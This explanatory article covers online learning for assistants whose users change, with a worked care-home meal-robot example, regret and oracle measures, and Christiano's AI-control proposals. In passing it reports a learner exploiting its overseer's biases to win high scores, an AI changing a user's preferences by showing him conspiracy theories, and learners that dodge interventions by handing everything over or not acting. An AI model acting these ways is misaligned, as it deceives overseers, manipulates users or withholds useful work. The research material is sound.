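# Online learning for safe assistant behaviour when users change

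## How an assistant learns from the people it serves

An assistant is a robot or software agent that acts for a person, for example by bringing a drink or picking a product in an online shop. To do this well, it needs to know what the person wants and what would harm them, and nobody can tell it all of this in advance. Developers can train an assistant on stored data before anyone uses it. They can also let it keep learning while it works, from feedback on its actions. Computer scientists call this online learning. "Online" here means that the data arrive bit by bit and the learner has to act before it has seen them all, whether or not the internet is involved.

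But a person's tastes can shift, or a care home can take in residents unlike the ones it had before. Any such change over time is called drift. Drift can make a correct estimate wrong while the assistant keeps acting on it with full confidence. Researchers study how far an online learner falls short of an oracle, an imagined assistant that already has the information the learner lacks. They also study how often the learner breaks a safety limit, how much harm its mistakes and its caution do, and whether it regains its earlier performance. Much of the evidence comes from simulated users and small tasks.

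### One round at a time

The usual description splits the assistant's working life into rounds, and each round runs like this:

1. A request reaches the assistant, along with whatever it can observe about the situation.
2. The assistant acts on the request, asks the user a question first, or hands the request over to a human.
3. Feedback may follow. Often none does.
4. The assistant updates its estimate of what its users want or need, and the next round begins.

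*Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) formalises this problem for agents built on language models. In each round, the user has a true set of preferences that the agent cannot see. The agent keeps a written memory as its estimate of those preferences, and chooses an action based on the instruction, the current scene and the relevant notes in memory. The loss for the round is 0 if the action matches the best one under the true preferences and 1 if it does not. The agent aims to keep its total loss over all rounds low.

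They illustrate this with a user named Kate. On the first day, Kate asks for her favourite drink. The agent has no note about it, so it asks, learns that it is Coke, and stores the answer before acting. On the second day, Kate is sleepy and wants a drink. The agent brings Coke, Kate replies that she prefers tea when sleepy, and the agent stores this too. On the third day it brings tea, but by now Kate prefers coffee. The agent avoided an error on the first day because it could see that its memory had a gap. On the third day its note was out of date, but the request seemed clear, so it had no reason to ask, and only Kate's complaint afterwards could correct the memory.

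That protocol does not include hand-overs, though they matter a great deal for safety. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2025) describes a related idea, in which the learner can put a limited number of queries to a mentor who knows better. The learner can learn from the mentor's replies, but after a hand-over the robot may never find out what the right action would have been, for example if a carer deals with the request in another room.

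### What each kind of feedback reveals

An answer to a question is the most direct kind of feedback. Suppose the agent asks a question with *m* possible answers, chosen so that each is about equally likely. Liang and colleagues calculate that every such question divides the remaining chance of a wrong action by *m*, so after *k* questions the chance is at most 1/*m*ᵏ. Two questions with four options each reduce it to at most one in sixteen. This assumes that the user answers truthfully and that the agent knows it should ask.

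People correct an assistant while it is acting or after it has finished. They often correct a robot arm by pushing it onto a different path. *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) describes how robots use such pushes to learn a reward function, a rule that scores possible motions, and then look for the motion with the best score. A correction shows that the person prefers the new path to the robot's original one, but not whether another path would have been better still. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) uses this kind of comparison to train a reward model to score the person's behaviour above nearby alternatives, which lets one model learn from demonstrations and stated preferences as well.

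The timing of the robot's updates also matters. Some systems collect a batch of corrections and learn from them all at once. Others adjust after every correction, so the person can see how the robot interpreted the last push and can push again if it misunderstood. With batches, according to the 2023 review, the user may not be able to tell which correction taught the robot what.

An intervention carries less information than a correction. A supervisor who presses an emergency stop shows that the robot must not continue what it is doing, but not what it should do instead. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, worked out how much this leaves undetermined. They describe a supervisor by the probability of a stop for each action in each situation. If the supervisor stops every action that differs from the best one, a robot can avoid all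 stops only by behaving perfectly. If the supervisor stops just one particular bad action, a huge range of behaviours avoids all stops, and many of them are useless. In one of their simulations, a lunar lander was stopped whenever it came down too fast near the ground. A method that learned only to avoid interventions kept the lander away from the ground altogether. Their own method, which starts from an earlier policy that already carries some information about the task and changes it to avoid the stops, did land. An assistant can fall into the same trap, because it will rarely draw a complaint if it passes every request to a human.

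Ratings and choices take less effort from the user, and they vary in how much information they give. A choice between two options yields at most one bit, according to *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021), and the choice becomes noisy when the user hardly cares either way. Some systems therefore accept "about equal" as a reply. Scale feedback has the user pick a point on a near-continuous scale between the two options, so the robot also learns how strongly the user prefers one of them.

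Silence is the hardest feedback to interpret. In the framework of Liang and colleagues, the memory stays the same if the user gives no feedback after the action or only says thank you. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) reviews earlier work that treats the absence of an intervention as evidence about how good the robot's behaviour was, and other work that uses the timing of corrections. Both approaches need someone to be watching. A user may say nothing because the meal was fine or because they have left the room, so an assistant that counts every silence as approval will grow more certain of an estimate that nobody has checked.

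### The meal robot

In an invented example, a robot takes meal requests in a care home, one user per round. It can either serve the meal at once or hand the request to a carer, who always deals with it safely. Some users have an undisclosed allergy. The robot cannot identify them beforehand and, to keep the example simple, cannot ask. Serving one of these users is a safety violation, which is an outcome that breaks a stated safety limit. Serving a meal that someone merely dislikes does not count as one.

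| Action | Cost if the user has no allergy | Cost if the user has an undisclosed allergy | What the robot learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serve | 0 | 10 | Whether this user is allergic |
| Hand over | 1 | 1 | Nothing about this user |

The table measures penalties in hand-overs, so a violation, at 10, counts as ten times as bad as taking up a carer's time once. With these numbers, the robot's decision depends only on *p*, the share of users who have an undisclosed allergy. Serving incurs a penalty of 10 with probability *p* and nothing otherwise, which averages 10*p*. Handing over always incurs a penalty of 1. The robot should therefore hand over when 10*p* > 1, that is, when more than 10% of users have an undisclosed allergy. This threshold is the penalty for a hand-over divided by the penalty for a violation, so it would fall to 1% if the penalty for a violation were 100.

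The robot does not know *p*, so it estimates it as the fraction of users it has served who were allergic, and it hands over whenever this estimate is above 10%. Handed-over requests don't count towards the estimate, because the robot learns whether a user is allergic only by serving them. Feedback that arrives only if the assistant takes a certain action is called one-sided feedback. The example is easier than real life in that every allergic user the robot serves visibly reacts, so no reaction always means no allergy.

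In the main scenario, the true share is 5% for the first 500 rounds and 40% for the next 500, perhaps because a new group of residents has moved in. The user distribution (the mix of people whose requests reach the robot) changes in one step and without any announcement, though no individual user changes. In the first half, serving has an average loss of 0.5 per round, compared with 1 for a hand-over, so the robot should serve. In the second half, the average loss from serving rises to 4, so the robot should hand over every time.

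Chance can distort such a simple estimate early on, when a single allergic user among the first nine would push it over 10%. The basic calculation therefore uses average counts, for instance 25 allergic users among the first 500 served. The 10% rule is also based only on the current round. Serving a user provides the robot's only information for later rounds, but the rule gives that benefit no value.

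### Where the hope came from

The idea that learning during use would cope with changes like this one is about a decade old in AI safety. Its clearest early form is *Steps towards safe AI from online learning*, a proposal by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. The proposal is part of a series of speculative posts, *Paul Christiano's AI control blog*, whose index page he last edited in February 2016. In each round, the learner receives a question, gives an answer and gets a score between −1 and 1. It uses a log of past questions, answers and scores to find the answer that will score best. To turn the learner into an agent, one asks it what the AI should do and carries out the answer.

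The scores come from a human overseer, whom Christiano calls Hugh. Hugh reviews only a random share of the answers, which keeps his workload manageable and gives him time to review each one thoroughly. While deciding on a score, he can ask the same learner sub-questions. After he gives the score, the system picks one of those sub-questions at random and has him score its answer too, repeating the process down to a fixed depth. He can also wait to give a score until he sees the consequences, such as whether a building stands or collapses. Since a score on its own implicitly compares an answer with some unknown alternative, he may prefer to ask the learner for a better option and compare the two.

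In a follow-up, *Challenges for safe AI from RL*, Christiano wrote that he "probably wouldn't want to bank on the proposal". The most obvious problem was that the learner looks for answers that Hugh will score highly, and these may exploit Hugh's biases instead of serving his interests. Christiano was more troubled by the possibility that no human could understand the best plans or the reasoning behind them, so that Hugh could tell whether a plan was safe only after seeing how it turned out. He thought this unlikely but had no compelling argument against it.

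### Training once, and learning throughout

*Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, from the same series, shows most plainly what online learning was supposed to add. Developers normally collect and label data, train a system and then deploy it. If the problem changes afterwards, the training data become less and less relevant. The post proposes continuing to label a small random sample of the cases the system meets in use, and choosing the sample only after the system has answered. As long as the system cannot predict which cases will be sampled, the cases it trains on cannot differ noticeably from the cases that matter. *Human in counterfactual loop* lists a related advantage, which is that the system's prediction of what the human would approve can change as the environment does.

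The mathematical guarantees also differ. A guarantee for a system trained once covers new cases only if they come from the same distribution as the training data. *Online guarantees and AI control* observes that cases collected after training normally don't. An online guarantee holds for any sequence of cases, including one that drifts. It ensures that the learner's total performance will be close to that of the best fixed strategy in some comparison class. This guarantee is weak for the meal robot, because no fixed choice between serving and handing over is right in both halves of the scenario.

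Even a system that keeps learning may do badly for a while when its inputs change, as Christiano accepts in a later post, *low stakes alignment*. He argues that retraining on the new data will eventually correct it. The total harm stays small only if no short run of decisions can do much damage before the retraining takes effect. A commenter in an Alignment Forum discussion, *do mesa optimizer risk arguments rely on the train test*, is more sceptical, pointing out that every step of online learning amounts to training on all earlier steps and deploying on the next one. In the commenter's view, the real difference is that ordinary training happens in a sandbox, whereas an online learner makes its mistakes on actual users.

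The meal robot also differs from Christiano's scheme in the feedback it gets. Hugh's sample is random, so he may review any answer, whatever the learner chose to do, whereas the robot gets feedback only on the users it serves. *Online guarantees and AI control* quantifies the effect of this difference. A learner's shortfall grows with the logarithm of the number of strategies if it can work out afterwards how well the strategies it did not use would have done, but typically grows in proportion to the number itself if it has to try a strategy to find out. For a thousand strategies, ignoring constants, the shortfalls are about ten and a thousand. The robot has very few strategies to compare, but it is in the second situation whenever it hands a request over, because it learns nothing about what would have happened if it had served the user.

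## What can change in the users and in their situation

In the meal robot's scenario, the share of allergic users jumps from 5% to 40% because new residents move in. The robot could see the same jump in reactions for other reasons, and the right response depends on the reason. Four kinds of change matter for an assistant:

- A person changes. A resident who could eat anything last month now takes a medicine that reacts badly with grapefruit.
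- The mix of people changes. Each resident stays the same, but some leave, others arrive, or some start asking for meals more often.
- The situation changes. The residents and their allergies stay the same, but the kitchen starts cooking with peanut oil.
- The assistant changes what its users do or want. Residents who have reacted to the robot's meals go straight to a carer from then on, so the robot meets fewer allergic people although nobody's allergy has gone away.

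People's preferences can shift within weeks. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) followed 160 people for 13 weeks. At each survey, participants named something new they planned to do in the next fortnight and rated, on a seven-point scale, six preferences that it might affect. Two weeks later they rated the same six again. After 17.5% of the 470 events that went ahead, between two and five of the six ratings had moved by at least three points. Participants chose preferences they thought the event might affect, so this figure is not a rate of change for preferences in general. Some of the movement may also be noise, since people seldom rate the same thing identically twice.

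### Identical data, different remedies

Suppose the care home has 100 residents, who ask for meals equally often and in random order, and five of them have an undisclosed allergy. In one case, 35 residents without an allergy move out and 35 with an allergy move in. In the other, nobody moves, but 35 residents develop an allergy. Either way, the share of residents with an allergy rises from 5% to 40%. The robot only counts servings and reactions, so the counts have the same probabilities in both cases, and no analysis of them can show which one happened.

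A robot that knows only the counts should hand over every request in both versions. The difference matters once somebody keeps names. Suppose a carer has a list of the 95 residents who can eat the meal safely, and the robot serves anyone on the list and hands over everyone else. Consider one request from each resident after the change. If people have moved, 60 of those on the list still live there and can all eat the meal. The robot hands over the other 40 requests, which add 1 each to the total, so the total is 40, compared with 100 for handing over everyone. If the residents themselves have changed, all 95 still live there, but 35 of them now react to the meal. The total is then 355, of which 350 comes from violations. The home should keep its list and check the newcomers if people have moved, and check everybody again if the residents themselves have changed.

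Economists face the same problem with market data. *The geometry of consumer preference aggregation* (2024) gives the example of a population that spends a third of its income on one good and two thirds on another. Total demand is the same whether everyone splits their money this way or people with a third of the income buy only the first good and the rest buy only the second. *Identifying Behavioral Types* (2026) examines when totals are enough to recover the underlying types, whether types vary between people or within one person over time. Its approach relies on outside knowledge of which types could choose which option.

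Li and colleagues point out that one user's conversation history can fit several different sequences of preference changes. They therefore test models on generated conversations, where they know when and why each simulated user changed.

### A preference with a condition attached

In the example by Liang and colleagues, we can think of the user Kate's preference as a rule that assigns a drink to each situation: tea when she is sleepy, Coke otherwise. When she first wanted tea instead of Coke, she had become sleepy, but the rule was the same. Her later move to coffee changed the rule itself, which is what happens when preferences drift.

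To tell a changed preference from a changed situation, an agent can check whether the user returns to the old choice when the old situation returns. If Kate wants tea only when she is sleepy, an agent that replaces "Coke" with "tea" in its memory will bring the wrong drink when she is next wide awake. The opposite mistake is to treat a real change as an exception and keep using the outdated note. A user's usual situation can also change gradually. If Kate takes a night job and is sleepy most days, she will choose tea more often, and an agent that records only her drinks can't tell this from a change in taste.

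Some changes don't last. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) analyses 1,554 engagement histories of individual users, drawn from real activity data. In 77% of them, the user kept returning to the same category, in 13% the interest faded, and in 1% it spiked briefly. A spike may reflect a passing need or the start of a lasting interest, and the paper recommends treating it as temporary unless later evidence shows that the interest has lasted.

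### Two measures of drift

Researchers usually measure drift either by the number of switches, *K*, which counts how often something changes from one round to the next, or by total variation, *V*, which adds up the sizes of those changes. For example, if *p*ₜ is the allergic share in round *t*, then *K* is the number of rounds in which *p*ₜ ≠ *p*ₜ₋₁, and *V* is the sum of |*p*ₜ − *p*ₜ₋₁| over all rounds after the first.

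| How the allergic share moves | Switches *K* | Total variation *V* | Changes in the robot's best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jumps once from 5% to 40% | 1 | 0.35 | 1 |
| Rises evenly from 5% to 40% in 500 steps | 500 | 0.35 | 1 |
| Alternates between 5% and 6% for 1,000 rounds | 999 | 9.99 | 0 |

The jump is abrupt drift and the even rise is gradual drift. They have the same total variation, but the gradual rise looks 500 times worse when measured by *K*. In the last row both measures are large, even though the robot should just keep serving.

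In *ANACONDA*, Kleine Buening and Saha (2022) discuss this weakness for learners that offer two items per round and see which one the user prefers. In one of their examples, the best of three items beats each of the others 55% of the time in every round. One of the other two is certain to beat the other, and which one that is switches every round. Both *K* and *V* therefore grow with every round, yet the right recommendation never changes. They propose counting only changes in the best item, but this count can miss changes that affect safety. If the allergic share rises from 5% to 9%, the meal robot should still serve, but violations nearly double.

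Conventions also differ between papers. *A New Algorithm for Non-stationary Contextual Bandits* (2019) counts switches plus one, so the meal robot's single jump counts as 2. It also adds up the changes in the probabilities of all outcomes, which gives the jump a variation of 0.70 because the allergic share rises by 0.35 and the non-allergic share falls by 0.35. The paper applies both measures to situations and rewards jointly, so they register a change in either but don't show which one changed.

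### Users who are still finding out what they like

Sometimes a user's behaviour changes only because the user is learning. Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019), in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, built a model of this case. A multi-armed bandit, named after slot machines, is a repeated choice between options whose average rewards are unknown at first. In the assistive version, each round has three steps:

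1. The human suggests an option.
2. The robot picks an option, which may be a different one.
3. The human sees which option the robot picked and what reward it brought. The robot never sees the reward.

The average rewards stay fixed, so a fully informed human would always want the same thing. Only the suggestions change, as the human gains experience.

A robot can easily help a human who already knows the best option by picking whatever the human has suggested most often. Chan and colleagues prove that the robot's expected total loss then stays below a fixed limit, however long the two work together, if the human suggests the best option more often than any other and each suggestion is independent of the rest. With two options that the human suggests 80% and 20% of the time, the limit is five times the difference between the options' average rewards. In an ordinary bandit, by contrast, a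 learner's loss has to grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds.

The same robot can fail permanently if the human is still learning. Imagine a resident who knows exactly how much they like porridge and has just tried muesli, which they would like better on average. By chance, the first bowl is bad. The resident always suggests the breakfast with the best average so far, so they go back to porridge. Once porridge is also the most frequent suggestion, the robot serves it every day and the resident never gets new evidence about muesli. Chan and colleagues prove that there are problems in which this happens with positive probability, so the average loss per round does not shrink to zero. The resident could get stuck without a robot too, but a robot that treats suggestions as settled preferences does nothing to make them try muesli again.

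The robot can solve this by exploring on the human's behalf. It keeps serving every option, at ever longer intervals, and otherwise follows the human's most frequent suggestion. The average loss then falls to zero, as long as that suggestion is the option with the best record so far. This works for porridge and muesli, but the model has no safety limit, and the meal robot could not try every dish on a resident with an allergy.

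How much the robot can help depends on how much the human's suggestions reveal about the results. A human who repeats the last option after a good result and switches at random after a bad one does poorly alone, because they keep returning to inferior options. But each suggestion shows the robot whether the last result was good, so the robot can choose as well as if it saw the rewards itself. In simulations with four options and 50 rounds, this pair had an average regret of 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the best strategy without help.

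In general, for the robot to pick a wrong option with probability at most *f*, the suggestions so far must carry at least (1 − *f*) log₂*N* − 1 bits of information about which of the *N* options is best. With four options and a 10% error rate, that is 0.8 bits. The human can only pass on what they have experienced, which is another reason for the robot to let them sample the options.

The simulations also showed that a robot's help can lower the total reward if the robot assumes the human's preferences are settled. Chan and colleagues tested four imperfect ways of learning. When they trained the robot for the way the human actually learned, its help raised the total reward in all four cases, by between 0.60 and 3.75. When they trained it for a human who already knows the best option, its help lowered the total reward in three of the four, by as much as 3.95. Training it for the wrong way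 of learning could also lower the reward.

In a variant where the robot either acts or lets the human act, the trained robot first tried out options for the human, then watched what the human chose, and then stuck with its best guess. It skipped the first step if it had been trained on the assumption that the human already knew the options.

The humans in these experiments were all simple programs, but real users revise their views with experience. *How Does Delegation in Social Interaction Evolve Over Time?* (2026) describes blind people's repeated sessions with a navigation robot. One participant at first did not want the robot to deal with bystanders, but later found it more effective at asking them to move. Another preferred the robot to take the lead throughout. The preferences users state in a first session may therefore be little more than guesses about what they will like.

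### When the assistant changes what people want

An assistant can also change users' preferences. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people whether they wanted to discuss an emotional experience with a human or an AI, then randomly assigned them to one or the other. After a five-minute chat with the AI, people were more willing to choose it again, whether or not they had originally wanted it. Because the assignment was random, the shift was an effect of the conversation rather than of who chose to have it. In a separate 28-day study of 981 people, daily conversations moved preferences towards AI and away from humans, but only when they were personal.

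An assistant that aims to please has a problem if its actions can change what pleases the user. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) model this with actions that can change both the surroundings and how the person evaluates them. In their example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob would at first score this −100, but it turns him into a believer who scores each later exposure +100. If the AI adds up Bob's scores as he gives them, converting him gives a positive total from the third round on.

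Judging everything by Bob's original preferences would avoid this, but it would also lock in whatever he wanted at the start. A therapy chatbot built that way might keep encouraging unhealthy thought patterns that its user would otherwise have come to question. Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible objectives. Each either risked rewarding undesirable influence or was so cautious that the AI would often do nothing.

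*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limits on how much a system may shift someone's preferences, both at each step and in total over a period. These limits are much like a cap on total variation, but they cover only the assistant's share of the drift. Applying them requires knowing how the person would have changed without the assistant. Shi and colleagues could estimate the effect of a conversation by random assignment, but an assistant serving a single user has no comparison group.

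### When help alters the training data

A robot's help can distort its data even if everyone's wishes stay the same. Suppose someone carries a bowl to the table every morning. Once the robot starts doing this first, the record of the person's actions no longer shows the habit. If the robot puts the bowl in the wrong place, the record includes a trip the person would not have made without the robot.

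Patel and Chernova (2026), in *Robots That Take Initiative*, measured the effect in three simulated households. Their robots learned household routines, tried to move objects before the user needed them, and retrained every five days on all earlier data, including their own actions. The main score, net actions saved, was the number of user actions the robot made unnecessary minus the number the user added to undo its mistakes, as a percentage of what the user would have done without a robot. To isolate the effect of altered training data, Patel and Chernova compared robots that had only watched until the final five days with robots that had acted and retrained throughout.

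| Method | Net actions saved after only watching | Net actions saved after acting all along | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLaTe-PRO | 24.2% | 16.6% | −7.6 |
| GAP | 36.1% | 30.8% | −5.3 |
| STREAK | 0.4% | 20.3% | +19.9 |

SLaTe-PRO, an earlier method that predicts where objects will go next, lost almost a third of its savings. GAP, Patel and Chernova's own method, infers the user's goals and gives recent data more weight. It lost about 15% of its savings, but the share of the user's actions disrupted by having to fetch a misplaced object fell from 16.0% to 10.1%. STREAK, a continual learner designed to keep training as the data shift, improved greatly.

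The scripted user in this comparison followed a fixed routine, skipped whatever the robot had already done, and collected misplaced objects from wherever the robot had left them. In the main experiments, Patel and Chernova also had a language model play the user, which could accept, undo or redirect the robot's moves. With this user, STREAK scored −159.9%, meaning it created about 1.6 extra actions for each action in the original routine. Its improvement with the scripted user is therefore weak evidence that continual learning solves the problem. Leaving rejected robot moves out of the training data reduced savings by 14.3 points with the scripted user.

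Neither simulated user could take up new goals, but real people might. Patel and Chernova note that someone whose robot makes the toast may find time to cook an omelette instead of scrambled eggs.

### One user's teaching in another user's corrections

If several people share a robot, each corrects a machine that the others have already shaped. Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *Who Taught the Robot That?*, studied this in two simulated tasks. In one, a robot carries an object through either a low or a high gap in a wall. Three users take turns correcting it, and the robot retrains after each turn. All the users were scripted, and their preferences never changed.

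The influence depends on how people correct the robot. A user who takes over the controls supplies their own action. A user who only nudges the robot produces a mixture:

recorded action = (1 − *α*) × robot's action + *α* × user's preferred action

Here *α* is the strength of the nudge. Suppose B wants a steering value of 1 and nudges with *α* = 0.3. If the robot was going to steer at 0.6, the recorded correction is 0.72. If A has taught it to steer at 0.2, the correction is 0.44. B wants the same thing both times, but someone looking only at the recorded corrections might conclude that B had changed.

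Because the users were programs, Pathak and Krishna could rerun the experiment without one of them and see how the others' corrections changed. When the corrections were takeovers, the remaining users intervened about as often, but for a slightly different mix of reasons, such as the wrong gap or too much speed.

Nudges had a larger effect. Pathak and Krishna deleted one user's corrections, retrained the robot on the rest, and compared it with a robot trained without that user from the start. With nudges of strength 0.3, the two robots' actions differed by 0.0047 on average, where the largest possible action was 0.05. The difference fell to 0.0023 in a control experiment where everyone corrected the original, untaught robot, so that nobody's corrections could reflect anyone else's. With takeovers, it was 0.0038 in both experiments. About half of the difference with nudges therefore came from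 the users' influence on one another. Replacing the mixed corrections with ones based on each user's true preferred action barely reduced the difference, because the deleted user had also affected which situations the others got to correct.

A user's influence can also outlast their departure. In another experiment, a user called H left, and the remaining users all preferred the other gap. At first, the robot took H's gap 66 percentage points more often than a robot that H had never used. After eight more rounds of corrections, the difference was still 10 points, because the robot still reused H's stored corrections in training. When Pathak and Krishna deleted those corrections, the difference fell to 1 point.

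## The oracle an assistant is compared with

Some requests are hard for any assistant to get right, so total loss alone is a poor measure of how well an assistant has learned. Researchers therefore measure regret, which is the assistant's total loss minus that of an oracle or some fixed policy on the same requests. The same assistant's regret can be almost zero or very large, depending on which oracle or policy it is compared with.

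In the formulas below, *T* is the number of rounds, *a*ₜ is the learner's action in round *t*, and *c*ₜ(*a*) is the loss that action *a* would have caused in that round. Every Σ sums over rounds 1 to *T*.

### The best fixed policy in hindsight

The classical standard is the single policy that would have been cheapest over the whole period. We pick it with hindsight, but it can't change along the way:

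static regret = Σ *c*ₜ(*a*ₜ) − minₐ Σ *c*ₜ(*a*)

The meal robot cannot tell its users apart, so only two fixed policies are worth considering. Always serving gives a loss of 250 in the first half and 2,000 in the second. Always handing over gives a total loss of 1,000, which is the benchmark the robot should match.

*On the Relation Between Interval Regret and Dynamic Regret* (2026) calls static regret inadequate as a guide for designing learners in changing environments. However, a fixed policy can still respond to change if its actions depend on what the user does. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a human who knows their current preference, which may change every round, and an assistant that sees only the human's actions. Its standard is the best pair of fixed rules, one for how the human acts on each preference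 and one for how the assistant responds to each action. If residents with an allergy could press a red button, "hand over when someone presses the button" would also be a fixed policy, and its loss would be only 225.

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give algorithms that let the human and the assistant approach 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%, of the best pair's total reward. They prove that no algorithm with a practical running time can guarantee a larger share unless RP = NP, which most complexity theorists think is false. They therefore measure regret against this share, so if the best pair earns 900, a learner that earns 569 has no regret. The result requires the sequence of preferences to be fixed before the first round, so it does not cover an assistant that changes what its users want.

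### Oracles that keep up with the users

Dynamic regret compares the learner with a sequence of actions *u*ₜ that may change from round to round:

dynamic regret = Σ *c*ₜ(*a*ₜ) − Σ *c*ₜ(*u*ₜ)

*From Switching to Dynamic Regret* (2026) explains how restricting this sequence gives other measures. Requiring *u*ₜ to stay the same throughout gives static regret, and limiting the number of times it may change gives switching regret. For an assistant, the important question is what information is available to the oracle when it picks *u*ₜ.

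A mix-aware oracle knows the current user distribution but not who is who. If *m*ₜ(*a*) is the average cost of action *a* under the current mix, the learner's regret against this oracle is:

Σ *m*ₜ(*a*ₜ) − Σ minₐ *m*ₜ(*a*)

In the care home, *m*ₜ is 10*p*ₜ for serving and 1 for handing over. The oracle serves everyone in the first half, for a loss of 250, and hands everyone over in the second, for a loss of 500. Its total loss is 750.

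A user-aware oracle knows each person, so it can pick the cheapest action for the actual user:

Σ *c*ₜ(*a*ₜ) − Σ minₐ *c*ₜ(*a*)

The oracle hands over the 25 allergic users in the first half and the 200 in the second. It serves everybody else without loss, so its total loss is 225.

Researchers use both kinds of oracle. Liang and colleagues' oracle knows the user's true preferences in every round and is never wrong, so the regret is the number of mistakes the learner makes. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) studies systems that can pay an expert for an answer. Its oracle picks the action that is best on average before any expert has answered, so it is closer to the mix-aware kind.

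An oracle that can change its action every round can also keep the same one throughout. *Regret Bounds for Competitive Resource Allocation with Endogenous Costs* (2026) notes that dynamic regret, measured against the best action in each round, is therefore never smaller than static regret.

### Gaps that learning cannot close

In the first half of the scenario, the user-aware oracle has an average loss of 0.05 per round. A robot that cannot identify allergic users has an average loss of at least 0.5, whatever strategy it uses. The gap is 0.45 per round in the first half and 0.6 in the second, for a total of 525, and this total would keep growing for as long as the robot worked.

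Theorists hope for sublinear regret, which grows more slowly than the number of rounds *T*, so that the average gap per round shrinks towards zero. According to *Revisiting Smoothed Online Learning* (2026), it is well known that no learner can guarantee this for dynamic regret in the worst case. A learner can guarantee it if the oracle's actions don't change much. *Dynamic Regret Reduces to Kernelized Static Regret* (2025) gives the best achievable rate for a standard class of problems as √((1 + *P*)*T*), where the path length *P* is the total distance the oracle's actions move.

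The mix-aware oracle changes its action once in 1,000 rounds. If each change counts as a distance of 1, and we ignore constants, the formula gives about 45. The user-aware oracle changes its action about 287 times, because allergic and non-allergic users arrive in random order, and the formula gives about 537. Both figures also assume that the learner gets informative feedback every round, but the meal robot does not.

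Even the mix-aware oracle knows about the jump to 40% as soon as it happens, an advantage that no learner can fully make up. A learner that has been serving and has no warning will still serve in round 501, losing 3 more than the oracle on average. It then needs several reactions to tell a real change from bad luck.

A small total regret also doesn't show that the learner is right at any given moment, as *Dynamic Inverse Optimization under Drift and Shocks* (2025) warns about its own dynamic bound. A regret of 250 could come from slight inefficiency throughout or from two disastrous weeks after the residents changed.

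### An oracle with a safety limit

The oracles so far minimise cost and nothing else. Si Salem (2026), in *Bandits in Flux*, instead uses a comparator that must also keep within a limit, which may itself change over time. Let *x*ₜ be the probabilities with which the oracle takes each action, and *g*ₜ(*x*ₜ) the amount by which it exceeds the limit on average. The oracle then solves:

minimise Σ *c*ₜ(*x*ₜ), subject to *g*ₜ(*x*ₜ) ≤ 0 in every round

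If the care home accepts at most a 2% risk of a violation in any round, the excess is *p*ₜ times the probability of serving, minus 0.02. While 5% of users have an allergy, a mix-aware oracle can serve with a probability of at most 40%. Its loss in the first half rises from 250 to 400, its loss in the second half stays at 500, and its expected violations fall from 25 to 10. The limit doesn't affect the user-aware oracle, which never has a violation.

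Si Salem reports regret and violations separately, which is useful because a learner can do well on one by doing badly on the other. But the oracle must meet the limit in every round, while the learner must meet it only on average. A policy that serves 400 of the first 500 users and nobody afterwards has 20 violations, exactly 2% of all rounds, and a loss of 800. It beats the oracle's loss of 900 by using its whole allowance of violations early.

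Saligrama (2026), in *When Can Safe Controllers Adapt?*, holds the learner to a stricter rule than the oracle. The learner must be safe in every environment that seemed possible at the start, whereas the oracle knows the actual environment *θ* and only has to be safe there:

regret = best reward of any policy that is safe in *θ* − learner's reward in *θ*

In some systems, though not all, no learner can close this gap. For example, if the meal robot must keep the risk below 2% even when the share of allergic users may have just jumped to 40% without its knowledge, it can never serve with a probability above 5%. Its loss over the first half is then at least 487.5, compared with 400 for the oracle under the same limit.

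### The totals for the meal robot

Suppose a learner starts with the correct estimate of 5%, gives this starting value no extra weight, and averages all the data it collects. In the first half it serves everyone, as the mix-aware oracle does. After the change it keeps serving for 84 rounds, because the 500 rounds of old data hold its estimate down, and then it hands over the remaining 416 requests. Its expected loss is 250 + 336 + 416 = 1,002.

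| Policy | Total cost | Violations | Learner's regret against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best fixed policy: always hand over | 1,000 | 0 | 2 |
| Mix-aware oracle with a 2% limit | 900 | 10 | 102 |
| Mix-aware oracle | 750 | 25 | 252 |
| User-aware oracle | 225 | 0 | 777 |
| Learner that averages all its data | 1,002 | about 59 | – |

This learner looks almost perfect by static regret, at 0.002 per round. The 250 it saves in the first half, by serving when that is the better choice, nearly cancels the 252 it loses in the second half, by serving when it isn't. Its regret is 252 against the mix-aware oracle, which makes the same saving without the loss.

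The violations differ even more. The learner has almost the same cost as the policy of always handing over, but about 59 people have an allergic reaction under the learner and none under that policy.

The mix-aware oracle isn't the safest policy either. It lets 25 people have a reaction in the first half because the penalty for a violation is 10 and avoiding one means handing over 20 users on average. If the penalty were above 20, the same oracle would hand over everyone and have no violations. An oracle knows facts that the learner lacks, but its safety still depends on the penalties people set.

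### Whether an oracle is a fair standard

An obvious objection is that nobody could build these oracles, because nobody can know every resident's undisclosed allergies. A regret of 777 appears to penalise the robot for not knowing what residents haven't told it. A care home choosing between two real robots would learn more from comparing them with each other, or with what the carers do now.

The objection holds when the user-aware oracle is used as a target, but the oracle is more useful for measurement, because comparing several oracles shows where the regret of 777 comes from. The increase from 225 to 750 comes from not knowing the individual users. No better learning rule would reduce this 525, though an allergy register or a good question might. The other 252 comes from the delay after the change. A better learning rule could reduce this part, since the robot already receives evidence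 about the new mix while it is serving. Someone who saw only the total could not tell the two parts apart and might spend money on the wrong one.

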